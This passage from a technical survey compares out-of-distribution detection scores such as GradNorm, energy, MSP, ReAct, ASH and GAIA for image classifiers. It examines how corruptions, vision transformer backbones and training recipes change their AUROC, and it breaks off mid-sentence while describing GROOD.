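GradNorm lost 10.3 points on near-OOD images and 6.8 on far-OOD images, while MSP lost 15.2 and 12.9. On near-OOD images, GradNorm therefore went from three points behind MSP to two points ahead.

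The full-spectrum figures still include the clean images, which hides part of the damage. An AUROC for a mixed ID group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their sizes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so the changed images number 50,000 out of 95,000. Writing A for the near-OOD AUROC on the changed images alone, MSP's result gives

60.79 = (45/95) × 76.02 + (50/95) × A, so A ≈ 47%

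The same calculation gives about 53% for GradNorm. Neither score is much use for telling a changed image of a known class from a near-OOD image. GradNorm does much better on far-OOD images, at about 77% compared with 61% for MSP.

GradNorm's smaller loss may come from its output factor, which barely changes under moderate uncertainty when there are 1,000 classes. A change in appearance that lowers the classifier's confidence would therefore reduce MSP far more than GradNorm, unless the feature norm also fell. But only a fifth of the changed images come from ImageNet-C, so we can't tell from this test how much of either score's loss is due to corruption.

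### Is it fair to judge GradNorm on corruptions?

Huang and colleagues intended GradNorm to detect inputs that should receive no prediction, not familiar classes with a changed appearance. By that standard, separating clean photographs from corrupted ones is the wrong test for GradNorm, and an AUROC near 50% on it would be a good result. If clean and corrupted images of known classes had the same score distribution, adding the corrupted images to the ID group would not lower GradNorm's AUROC against OOD inputs.

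The full-spectrum test is fair to GradNorm because it measures what Huang and colleagues wanted the score to do. GradNorm holds up better than MSP on this test, but its near-OOD AUROC of 62.70% is still poor.

Someone who plans to use GradNorm to detect a failing camera should test it on corrupted images. Poor performance on them would be a reason to choose another score for that purpose, but it wouldn't be evidence that GradNorm is bad at detecting new classes.

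### The case for rejecting whatever the classifier gets wrong

A detector that accepts every image of a known class also accepts images the classifier mislabels. In the full-spectrum ImageNet test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% on clean images to 54.35% on the mixture of clean and changed images. That weighted average implies that it labelled only about 35% of the changed images correctly. An ideal full-spectrum detector would accept all 50,000 changed images, including roughly 33,000 that the classifier had mislabelled.

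Failure detection avoids this by accepting an image only if the classifier's label is correct. Yang and colleagues compared the two goals in *ImageNet-OOD*, using the same scores and images for both. They built a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K. The photographs come from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from, so they differ from the training images in subject much more than in style. They also removed classes that people could confuse with ImageNet-1K classes, such as "viola" with "violin".

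They tested nine scores, including energy but not GradNorm or the Gram detector, on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs when the new classes come from ImageNet-OOD and the known classes come from the set named in each row. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of known classes.

| Known-class images | Energy, new classes | MSP, new classes | Energy, failures | MSP, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
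| Clean ImageNet | 79.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 51.5% | 55.5% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.9% | 48.0% | 66.4% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.9% | 46.4% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Replacing clean photographs with corrupted ones lowers energy's AUROC for detecting new classes from 79.9% to 51.5%, close to guessing. With the same scores, AUROC rises to 75.5% when the goal is failure detection, because flagging a mislabelled image of a known class then counts as a success rather than an error. Many of the corrupted images with low energy scores must therefore be ones the classifier mislabelled.

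MSP beats energy at failure detection in every row. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared MSP with the largest logit, which ranks images much as energy does. On clean ImageNet, the two scores ranked images from new classes almost identically, but the largest logit ranked known-class images that the classifier had mislabelled higher than MSP did. Ranking these images higher helps a detector that should accept every known class but hurts one that should catch the classifier's mistakes.

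Failure detection isn't always the right goal either. Yang and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning needs to find new classes so that it can collect examples of them. An engineer might also want to correct the system when it mislabels a dog in fog, but that error doesn't call for a new class because the system already has a label for dogs.

### Do the scores respond more to appearance than to class?

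New classes could be closer to the training images than cartoons and corrupted photographs are. Yang and colleagues therefore divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from their nearest ImageNet neighbours. They measured this distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, energy was still better at flagging known classes in a new style than at flagging new classes.

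Another check used five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had not been trained on any images, so no image was more familiar to them than another, and an ideal detector would have an AUROC of about 50% on every comparison. AUROC stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the scores ranked severely blurred images as less familiar than clean ones and severely noisy images as more familiar.

Blur and noise can therefore move a score in opposite directions even in an untrained network. The direction for noise fits the earlier calculation that pixel noise adds activity after ReLU. Training can evidently change that direction, since noise lowered the energy score of most images in Kozyra and Reinert's test on CIFAR-10-C.

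### Finding errors among corrupted images

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether a score catches the classifier's mistakes on corrupted images by measuring how well it separates correct from incorrect predictions.

Kalita and Singh first used four convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet features and a new last layer trained on CIFAR-10. On clean images, MSP had an AUROC of 88.3% for finding errors and energy had 79.4%. On their own set of six corruptions at five severities, MSP fell to 81.5% and energy to 76.7%. Energy can therefore detect errors on corrupted images, but less well than MSP. They partly attribute energy's lower AUROC to the briefly trained last layers, which leave the scale of the logits poorly calibrated, so energy might do better on fully trained networks.

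They also tested 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. MSP detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 92.0% on clean images and 83.5% on the official CIFAR-10-C, pooled over all 19 corruptions and five severities.

Noise was the worst case because the networks stayed confident when they were wrong. Under the four noise corruptions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. A score based on the gap between the two largest logits detected errors on these images with an AUROC of 75.3%. Blurring each image slightly and checking how the prediction changed raised the AUROC to 87.8%. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes was probably a response to the noise.

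This method needs some knowledge of the corruption, because a failure detector tuned on one kind may not help with another. When Kalita and Singh combined confidence with several such checks and fitted the combination on labelled images with the same type of noise, AUROC rose by 13 points. It rose by 0.9 points when they fitted the combination on clean images, and by only 0.2 when they fitted it on blur, weather and digital corruptions. For blur, fitting it on the other kinds of corruption lowered AUROC by 4.6 points.

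### When the whole scene is corrupted

The tests so far mostly compare corrupted known classes with clean new ones, but fog on a road affects both.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, with both ID and OOD images corrupted. The detector compares an image with a phrase for each known class, such as "a photo of a chair", and with phrases for anything else, such as "an unrelated object". It measures how strongly the best class phrase stands out among all the phrases. With ImageNet as ID and four collections of new classes as OOD, the detector averaged an AUROC of 92.62% on clean images.

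AUROC stayed largely stable as Lee, Cao and colleagues increased the severity of several kinds of noise and blur. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused a more noticeable drop. They attribute the stability to CLIP's features, which they think reflect what an image shows more than its fine detail. Rewording the class phrases could affect AUROC considerably.

The design of the test may partly explain the result, because a shift common to both groups cancels out. One could separate the two explanations by corrupting only the known classes and checking whether AUROC drops. It would also help to know how many corrupted ID images pass a threshold set on clean ones. The experiment covers only CLIP's text-based score, so it doesn't show how energy, GradNorm or the Gram detector would perform on images of foggy roads.

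### Reporting every change

A third group of users, such as engineers watching for camera faults, wants to know about any change in the input, even if the label is still correct. For them, the sensitivity to style that Yang, Zhou and Liu criticise is an advantage, and their first-layer statistic may be a better starting point than a score built from the logits. The Gram detector, which relies on early layers, might also suit them.

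One score with two thresholds could serve several users if corrupted images of known classes scored clearly above images of new classes. With score A in the invented example, a system could accept images at 9 or above, accept those from 5 to 8 with a warning that the picture has changed, and withhold the label below 5. Energy's AUROC for ImageNet-C against ImageNet-OOD is only 51.5%, so its middle band would contain about as many images of new classes as corrupted images of known ones. A system that has to report both corruption and new classes would do better with a separate score for each.

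## Why do the scores fail on some backbones?

A score that is useful on one backbone can rank images in reverse order on another, and the clearest example is GradNorm on vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and mixes information between tokens in every layer.

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) tested GradNorm and several other scores on two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. ViT-B/16 compares all patches with one another, while Swin-T compares them within small windows. The table shows AUROCs on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

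| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 39.28% | 41.75% | 47.58% | 35.47% |
| ASH | 53.21% | 51.56% | 46.47% | 44.64% |
| ReAct | 69.26% | 85.69% | 75.64% | 88.23% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 74.11% | 90.60% | 71.62% | 89.37% |

GradNorm is below 50% in every column, although it works far better on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. ASH, which removes most of an image's activations and rescales the rest, also fails here, even though it is OpenOOD's best post-hoc score on that ResNet-50. ReAct computes an energy score after limiting large activations, so its results suggest that the logits of both transformers still separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

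Zhang and colleagues tested the same two architectures in OpenOOD. They expected the transformers to detect better than the ResNet-50 because the transformers classified ImageNet more accurately (81.14% and 81.59% against 76.18%), but they found no clear advantage. They suspect that most post-hoc scores don't suit transformers because researchers tailored the scores to convolutional networks.

### One architecture, opposite results

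*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) compared scores on six ImageNet classifiers: three transformers and three convolutional networks from different families, including a ResNet-50 variant. Averaged over all six networks and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places, AUROC was 53.13% for GradNorm, 78.11% for energy and 83.08% for MSP.

GradNorm's average of 53% is little better than guessing because the score worked well on some of the six networks and ranked images backwards on others. The next table shows AUROC averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which are OpenOOD's far-OOD sets for ImageNet. The rows marked "torchvision" use weights from that software library and repeat the results of Zhang and colleagues and of ElAraby and colleagues. The other rows come from the figures in *GEN*.

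| Network | Type | GradNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, torchvision | Convolutional | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50-D | Convolutional | 45.1% | 77.0% |
| BiT ResNetv2-101 | Convolutional | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| RepVGG | Convolutional | 54.7% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| ViT-B/16, torchvision | Transformer | 41.8% | Not reported |
| DeiT | Transformer | 31.7% | 76.9% |
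| Swin | Transformer | 38.8% | 89.7% |
| Swin-T, torchvision | Transformer | 35.5% | Not reported |

GradNorm's AUROC differs by 52 points between the two ViT-B/16 networks, even though they have the same architecture and were tested on almost the same images. GradNorm does even worse on DeiT, which trains this kind of network a third way. Its performance also varies widely among convolutional networks. It scores 45 points lower on ResNet-50-D, a modest revision of ResNet-50, than on ResNet-50 itself.

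So GradNorm doesn't fail on all transformers, and the results in *GROOD* come from two particular sets of weights. The ViT-B/16 on which GradNorm succeeds takes larger images (384 by 384 pixels) and is probably the version that Google first trained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than ImageNet-1K. The torchvision version was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

Energy also depends on the network, with AUROCs from 76.9% to 96.4%, but it never falls below 50% in this table.

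### Why does GradNorm reverse on Swin?

GradNorm multiplies the L1 norm of the penultimate features by an output factor, which measures how far the prediction is from an even split over the classes. *GEN* reports separate AUROCs for the feature norm and the output factor on Swin. ImageNet-O contains photographs of new classes, and the photographs were chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers.

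| OOD set | Feature norm alone | Output factor alone | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.05% | 94.64% | 33.79% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.32% | 92.45% | 45.52% |
| Textures | 15.65% | 86.33% | 37.12% |
| ImageNet-O | 22.55% | 82.91% | 50.27% |

The failure comes from the feature norm, since the output factor works well. GradNorm treats a larger feature norm as a sign that an image is familiar, but in about 96% of pairs, the iNaturalist image has a larger norm than the ImageNet image. The features still separate the two datasets well, and the feature norm would have an AUROC of 95.95% if its sign were reversed.

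The feature norm can also worsen detection on a network where GradNorm works reasonably well. On the BiT ResNetv2-101, the output factor alone has an AUROC of 82.51% on OpenImage-O, and multiplying it by the feature norm lowers the AUROC to 70.68%.

A temperature experiment in *GEN* supports this account. The results are captioned as an average over six networks, but the values at T = 1 match those for Swin alone. Lowering T from 1 to 0.2 reduced GradNorm's AUROC from 41.68% to 13.47%. At low temperatures the feature norm determines the ranking, and the norm alone has an average AUROC of 13.39% over the four OOD sets.

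### Does layer normalisation explain the reversal?

Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before the final linear layer. It rescales the D features x₁, …, x_D of one token to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale γᵢ and shift βᵢ to each:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

hᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ

The zᵢ therefore sum to zero and their squares sum to D. If every γᵢ is 1 and every βᵢ is 0, every image's feature vector has the same Euclidean length, √D, which is 27.7 for the 768 features of a ViT-B/16. The L1 norm can still vary, but in that case it measures how evenly the activity is spread across the features.

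| Pattern across 768 normalised features | Euclidean length | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly positive, one strongly negative, the rest zero | 27.7 | 39 |
| 48 strongly positive, 720 weakly negative | 27.7 | 372 |
| Values that follow a bell curve | 27.7 | 613 |
| Half at +1 and half at −1 | 27.7 | 768 |

Suppose a familiar image strongly activates a few dozen features that identify its class (second row), while an unfamiliar image weakly activates many features (third row). With 1,000 classes and a completely certain prediction, the familiar image has a GradNorm score of 372 × 1.998 = 743. The unfamiliar image scores 746 with a top probability of only 0.61 and the remainder spread evenly across the other classes. GradNorm therefore ranks the two images incorrectly, even though the classifier is much less certain about the unfamiliar one.

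Swin also averages the normalised tokens before the final layer. With the same simple values of γ and β, the squared length of this average is D times the mean cosine between all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. The average is therefore longest when all parts of the image produce similar features. A close-up of leaves might produce a larger norm than a photo of a dog in a cluttered room, which would fit the iNaturalist result, but this is conjecture.

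GradNorm may also fail because some backbones produce negative features. After ReLU, features can't be negative, so their L1 norm is their sum. Layer normalisation makes the features sum to zero, so before the learned scale and shift, exactly half of the L1 norm comes from negative features. A feature that the network has suppressed, perhaps because it contradicts the predicted class, then adds as much to GradNorm as a supporting feature of the same magnitude.

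Neither explanation is enough by itself. GradNorm reaches 93.6% on a ViT-B/16 that also has a final layer normalisation and negative features. It fails on both ResNet-50-D and RepVGG, which pass non-negative features to their last layer without layer normalisation. The Swin results show that the feature norm is reversed, but not which operation reverses it. Measuring both norms on the same images before and after the final normalisation would help identify that operation.

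Layer normalisation might also make the energy score respond less to lost contrast on a ViT than on a ResNet. Halving every value that enters a normalisation layer leaves its output essentially unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation halve too. Lost contrast can lower the energy score in a convolutional network by shortening the final feature vector, but in a ViT it would have to change the pattern of the features instead.

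### How training changes the features

The training recipe is a much better-supported explanation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores, including all three covered here, on 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. It used eight OOD datasets, grouped into near, far, extreme and synthetic.

Four of the recipes show a clear progression. MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels to match. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques, including label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others.

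| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC over 21 scores | Largest logit's FPR95 on iNaturalist | Mean feature length, relative to TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 89.07% | 30.62% | 2.91 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 57.70% | 2.22 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 70.93% | 1.40 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 77.52% | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises with each row while detection gets worse. The largest logit ranks images much as energy does, so detection with energy should worsen similarly. Lee and Kang found a large gap in energy's AUROC between two off-the-shelf ResNet-50s, which is consistent with this.

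Label smoothing could weaken the usual link between familiarity and long feature vectors. With an ordinary label, lengthening the vector of a correctly classified image usually lowers the loss, however long the vector already is. With 10% smoothing over 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the true logit exceeds the others by log 9,001, or about 9.1. Beyond that point, a longer vector raises the loss. Training therefore limits vector length for familiar images but not for images it never uses.

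The experiment confirms that features become shorter, but it doesn't separate the effect of label smoothing from those of MixUp and CutMix. The scores get worse because ID and OOD images overlap more, which Krumpl and colleagues measured for the largest logit. Shorter features alone don't necessarily harm a score, because shrinking every feature norm by the same factor leaves the ranking of norms unchanged.

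The recipes also change confidence. The TorchVision 2 network has an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 41.27 percentage points, up from 3.62 for the original recipe. Because the network is 80.92% accurate, overconfidence can account for at most 19.08 of those points. Underconfidence must account for the rest, and it lowers both MSP and GradNorm's output factor on many familiar images.

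DeiT and Swin are usually trained with MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing. These techniques could plausibly explain why GradNorm fails on both models, and perhaps also why it fails on some convolutional networks. Testing this would require training the same transformer with and without the techniques and measuring the feature norm each time.

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The particular pairing of recipe and score accounted for 21.05%, about three times as much as the score alone (7.08%). The recipe alone accounted for 9.69% and the OOD group for 34.22%. Without the near-OOD group, which is hard for every score, the pairing's share rose to about 34%.

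### Why logit scale matters for energy

Two networks can rank the classes identically for every image and still differ greatly in how well their energy scores detect out-of-distribution images. Dividing all the logits by two doesn't change the ranking, but in the Swin temperature experiment it lowered energy's average AUROC from 87.81% to 62.34%. MSP's average AUROC rose slightly, from 87.58% to 88.51%.

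The number of classes helps explain this. Suppose a familiar image has one logit of 10 and 999 logits of 0, while an unfamiliar image has one logit of 6 and 999 logits of 0.3.

| Image | Energy score, original logits | Energy score, halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10.04 | 7.05 |
| Unfamiliar | 7.47 | 7.07 |

At the original scale, the top logit dominates the familiar image's score. When the logits are halved, the 999 small ones contribute most of the sum for both images, and a slight difference between the two images' small logits reverses the ranking. A recipe that produces smaller logits could have the same effect.

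This example requires the average logit to differ between images. That is more plausible with Adam and similar optimisers, which are common in transformer training, than with ordinary gradient descent and weight decay. Experiments also suggest that small logits add noise. When Liu, Lochman and Zach computed energy from only the largest logits, detection improved on most of their networks, with the exception of ViT-B/16.

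### Can the Gram-matrix detector work on a transformer?

A transformer has no convolutional channel maps, but the detector can use its tokens instead, treating each feature as a channel and each token as a position. A ViT-B/16 with a 224-by-224 input has 196 patch tokens and usually a classification token, each with 768 features. With the classification token included, these form a 768-by-197 matrix, from which the detector can compute a Gram matrix as before.

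The entries would behave differently, however. Directly after layer normalisation, ignoring the learned scale and shift, the squared features of each token add up to 768, so the diagonal of the first-power Gram matrix always adds up to 197 × 768, or 151,296. In an early ReLU layer, noise might raise every diagonal entry at once, but here it can raise some only if others fall. The features can also be negative, so positive and negative products can cancel at odd powers.

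These differences don't seem to prevent detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained with different methods on ImageNet-1K alone. The Gram detector, nearest-neighbour distance and a relative version of the Mahalanobis score were comparatively robust, while methods that reshape activations got much worse. The Gram implementation followed the official one and used intermediate layers. *ICONIC-444* likewise reports that the Gram detector did best on average with two pre-trained vision transformers, although the images came from a single sorting machine.

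The detector was also comparatively robust to the stronger training recipes for ResNet-50, perhaps because it doesn't rely on the last layer alone. It performed close to chance at separating the network's correct predictions from its mistakes. This independence from the prediction may make the detector steadier across backbones, but also makes it a poor choice for catching misclassified images.

### A factorial comparison of 22 scores

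*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests 22 scores, including energy and GradNorm but not the Gram detector, across different networks, training methods and datasets. It compares VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch with three methods, with fine-tuned vision transformers. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet, with five seeds per combination of network and training method.

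Their main measures are two versions of the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks errors among accepted images. Since these areas aren't comparable across datasets, they ranked the scores within each test setting and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would explain. They compared pairs of scores with Conover's test and formed groups in which no pair differed significantly. The top group contains the best-ranked score.

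| Network | OOD images closest to training data | Intermediate | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy and largest logit most persistent | Energy and two geometry-based scores | Three geometry-based scores |
| Fine-tuned ViT | No single type of score | Mostly a reconstruction-error score | Mostly residual-based scores and pNML; GradNorm for Tiny ImageNet |

The pairwise tests don't correct for the large number of comparisons. A correction could add scores to a top group but not remove any, so a score's absence from a top group is only weak evidence that it is worse.

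GradNorm was the best single score in 13% of the ViT tests. On a ResNet-18 that the paper uses as an example, it was the worst of all 22 scores, at 226.11 against 175.89 for the best (lower is better). This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in *GROOD*, and another sign that knowing a backbone is a transformer is little help in predicting whether GradNorm will work.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for an explanation in neural collapse, the tendency in a well-trained network for each class's features to cluster around their mean and for the last-layer weights to align with those means. Their VGG-13s were much closer to this state than their ViTs. The average mismatch between weights and class means was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13s and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs, depending on the training set.

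Networks with similar geometry also tended to have similar rankings of scores. For the ViTs, the correlation between differences in geometry and differences in ranking was 0.70. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a model on the VGG-13s to recommend a shortlist of scores from geometry alone. Its shortlists worked well for ResNet-18s, but for the ViTs they did worse on average than random shortlists of the same size, so the relationship found within one family doesn't carry over to every other.

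The study can't separate architecture from pre-training, because the VGG-13s started from random weights and the ViTs from pre-trained ones.

### Architecture, pre-training, recipe and seed

Some comparisons hold most other factors fixed, which gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. The effects below come from different datasets and scores, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

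| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | ResNet-18 and recipe, CIFAR-10 | Standard deviation of 1 to 3 points for GradNorm, under 1 for energy, 3 to 5 for Gram |
| Stopping point within the last 15 epochs | One training setup, CIFAR-100 | Standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points for GradNorm |
| Version of the trained weights | BiT ResNetv2-101 | 2 points for GradNorm |
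| Recipe | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 31 points for energy |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | ConvNeXt-P, almond products | 25 points for MSP, under 1 for Gram |
| Recipe, image size and probably pre-training data | ViT-B/16 | 52 points for GradNorm |

Seeds and stopping points matter far less than training recipes, at least for energy and GradNorm. But even the 2-point difference between the BiT networks can change which score performs better. MSP leads GradNorm by 76.97% to 73.42% with the official weights, but trails it by 75.04% to 75.44% with the fine-tuned weights that Huang and colleagues used to introduce GradNorm. According to *GEN*, the fine-tuned weights also classify ImageNet less accurately than the official ones.

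A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k may have already seen the supposedly new classes, because one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets comes from that collection. A higher AUROC could then reflect familiarity with those classes as well as better features. Krumpl and colleagues therefore restricted their transformers to ImageNet-1K.

Swin, DeiT and ResNet-50-D differ in training as well as architecture, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much the architecture contributes.

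A backbone's size could also affect GradNorm. In the BiT family, the ResNetv2-101x3 has three times as many channels, and therefore penultimate features, as the 101x1. If the extra features tripled every image's feature norm and left the predictions unchanged, GradNorm would rank the images in the same order. It would do worse on the larger network only if the norm grew more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, or if the predictions changed. Size is unlikely to explain the transformer failures, because GradNorm fails on the torchvision versions of both Swin-T and ViT-B/16, and Swin-T has about a third as many weights.

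### Changing the network and the images together

An experiment would have to vary both the corruption and the backbone to explain why results on corrupted images differ between backbones. The two broad studies described above, by Krumpl and colleagues and by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, tested detection of new classes and other unrelated images, not standard corruptions.

Capelli and colleagues tested corrupted images on two backbones but didn't use any of the three scores. Yang and colleagues averaged their energy results on corrupted ImageNet images over 13 networks, so the reported figure doesn't show how much the results varied between networks.

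Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of GradNorm, repeating their full-spectrum ImageNet benchmark with seven ResNet-50 training recipes. The recipes include AugMix, which combines several altered copies of each training image, and PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures such as fractals.

| Recipe | GradNorm, near-OOD | GradNorm, far-OOD | MSP, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD |
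|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.70% | 83.49% | 60.79% | 72.32% |
| AugMix | 67.10% | 81.29% | 63.14% | 74.62% |
| RandAugment | 63.27% | 76.08% | 61.36% | 72.07% |
| PixMix | 61.07% | 70.00% | 62.51% | 73.47% |

GradNorm's advantage over MSP on this benchmark's far-OOD images depends heavily on the training recipe. Its AUROC is 11 points higher than MSP's after ordinary training but 3 points lower after PixMix. Across all seven recipes, GradNorm's AUROC varies by 13.5 points and MSP's by only 3.3.

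Only about a tenth of the ID images in this test are corrupted, and the paper doesn't give GradNorm's results for the same recipes on clean images alone. PixMix might have changed how GradNorm responds to corruption, to new classes or to both. Testing each recipe on clean and corrupted images separately, and recording the feature norm and output factor for each image, would distinguish these possibilities.

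## Which changes make such scores steadier?

A few large activations can raise the energy score of an unfamiliar image, and a large feature norm can reverse GradNorm's ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. Later methods limit the activations, use something other than the gradient's size, or train the classifier differently. These methods were mostly tested on new classes, so the results show how well they work across datasets and backbones, but not how they respond to blur or noise.

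### Clipping and pruning activations

Sun, Guo and Li proposed ReAct in 2021 as a small addition to scores such as energy. It sets a limit c, typically the 90th percentile of the penultimate-layer features of ID images, and replaces any larger feature with c. The last layer then computes the logits as usual.

Suppose a network has four penultimate-layer features, each with a weight of 1 for the dog class, and c is 3. For simplicity, the cat and horse logits stay at 2 and 1.

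| Image | Features | Dog logit, before and after clipping | Energy score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 10 → 10 | 10.00 → 10.00 |
| Teapot with one extreme feature | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 12 → 6 | 12.00 → 6.02 |
| Teapot with widespread activity | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 → 12 | 12.00 → 12.00 |
| Dog with one dominant feature | 8, 1, 1, 0 | 10 → 5 | 10.00 → 5.07 |

Clipping corrects the ranking of the first dog and the first teapot. It does nothing about the second teapot, so it wouldn't help with a corruption that raises many features slightly. It also makes the second dog look unfamiliar, because the evidence for its class is concentrated in one feature.

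ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes small activations instead of limiting large ones. For each image, it sets a fixed share of the activations to zero, smallest first. One version leaves the remaining activations unchanged, one multiplies them by a common factor, and one replaces them with equal values that add up to the original total. In the last version, pruning half of the first dog's features turns 3, 2, 3, 2 into 5, 0, 5, 0. A corruption that raises the total therefore raises the surviving features too.

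ReAct and ASH both work well on ImageNet. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ReAct raises the energy score's far-OOD AUROC from 89.47% to 93.67%, and ElAraby and colleagues list 95.1% for ASH. On CIFAR-10, however, ReAct lowers far-OOD AUROC from 91.21% to 90.42%, and ASH lowers it to 78.49%. ASH also lowers near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 87.58% to 75.27%.

The loss on CIFAR-10 depends on ASH's settings. In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested ASH on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 and got an average AUROC of 94.40%, compared with 92.15% for energy. They used the version without rescaling and picked ASH's best result, so the 94.40% reflects a well-chosen setting more than what a new user should expect.

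ReAct's effect relative to energy can also reverse. Seleznova and colleagues kept ReAct's limit at the same percentile throughout their tests. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-34 trained from scratch, its average AUROC was 20.95%, against 84.26% for energy. Chen and colleagues found that ReAct improved on energy on a different CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, with 81.76% against 74.24%.

Sparse features might explain some of these failures. If familiar images activate fewer than a tenth of their features, the 90th percentile after ReLU is zero, and clipping at that value sets every feature to zero. If they activate slightly more than a tenth, the clipping limit c may be low enough to remove most of the evidence for the class. Checking c before using ReAct would reveal this problem.

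ASH has a different problem with transformers: it performed close to chance on them in ElAraby and colleagues' tests. Layer normalisation makes the features sum to zero before the learned scale and shift. If the sum stays close to zero afterwards, the version of ASH that divides it equally among the surviving features sets them all close to zero. This follows from the formula, but nobody has shown that it caused the near-chance results.

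### GAIA and the pattern of zero gradients

GAIA uses attribution gradients, which measure how much a class's logit would change if one activation in a feature map changed slightly. Programs often use these gradients to highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. Chen and colleagues noticed that the highlighted regions were often messy for OOD images, and that fewer of the gradients were exactly zero.

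The GAIA-Z version turns this observation into a score in three steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every activation in the chosen layers.
2. For each channel, it calculates the share of positions where the gradient isn't zero.
3. It squares these shares, adds them up over all channels and layers, and takes the square root.

A higher score means the image looks less familiar. The score uses the share of positions in each channel with non-zero gradients, so 4 non-zero gradients in a channel with 16 positions give 0.25. This share can't exceed 1, however large the gradients are, so one channel can't dominate as it can in the Gram-matrix detector. But a tiny non-zero gradient counts as much as a huge one, so noise that switches on many ReLU units could raise the score, while blur that switches units off could lower it and make the image look more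 familiar.

The GAIA-A version uses the average gradient in each channel:

channel value = |average gradient inside the network| / √|average gradient at the last feature map|

GAIA-A's numerator measures how the last feature map responds to an earlier channel. Its denominator uses the gradient of the sum of all log-probabilities. This sum is a negative multiple of GradNorm's loss, plus a constant. GradNorm differentiates its loss with respect to the last layer's weights, which makes the feature norm a factor in the result. GAIA-A avoids this factor by differentiating with respect to the features.

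On ImageNet, the numerator alone had an average AUROC of 84.62% and the denominator alone 84.46%. Combining them gave 91.90%, compared with 86.31% for GradNorm on the same kind of network. GAIA-Z scored 86.89% on ImageNet but 99.28% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34.

These results depend on using deep layers. With only the first block, GAIA-Z's AUROC fell to 67.06% on CIFAR-10 and 49.62% on ImageNet. In the Gram-matrix detector, by contrast, the early layers were generally the most useful.

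Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers and suggest that the way transformers encode position makes attribution difficult. GAIA-Z also has a simpler problem, because many transformers use a smooth activation function called GELU instead of ReLU. GELU's gradient is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every share would be 1 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

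GAIA also needs a backward pass through the network for every image. In Seleznova and colleagues' timing test with a CIFAR-10 ResNetV2-50, GAIA-A processed 139 images per second, compared with 2,815 for the energy score.

### GROOD and a reference point for unfamiliar images

GROOD, a method from ElAraby and colleagues, computes a gradient with respect to a point in feature space instead of the network's weights. It first averages the penultimate-layer features of each class's training images to get a class prototype. It then creates one OOD prototype without using OOD images. To do this, it blends each training image's early activations with the average early activations of its second most likely class, passes the blends through the rest of the network and averages the resulting features.

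For a test image with feature vector h, GROOD uses the negative distances to all the prototypes as logits. Softmax turns these into probabilities, including p_ood, the probability assigned to the OOD prototype o. The gradient with respect to o is

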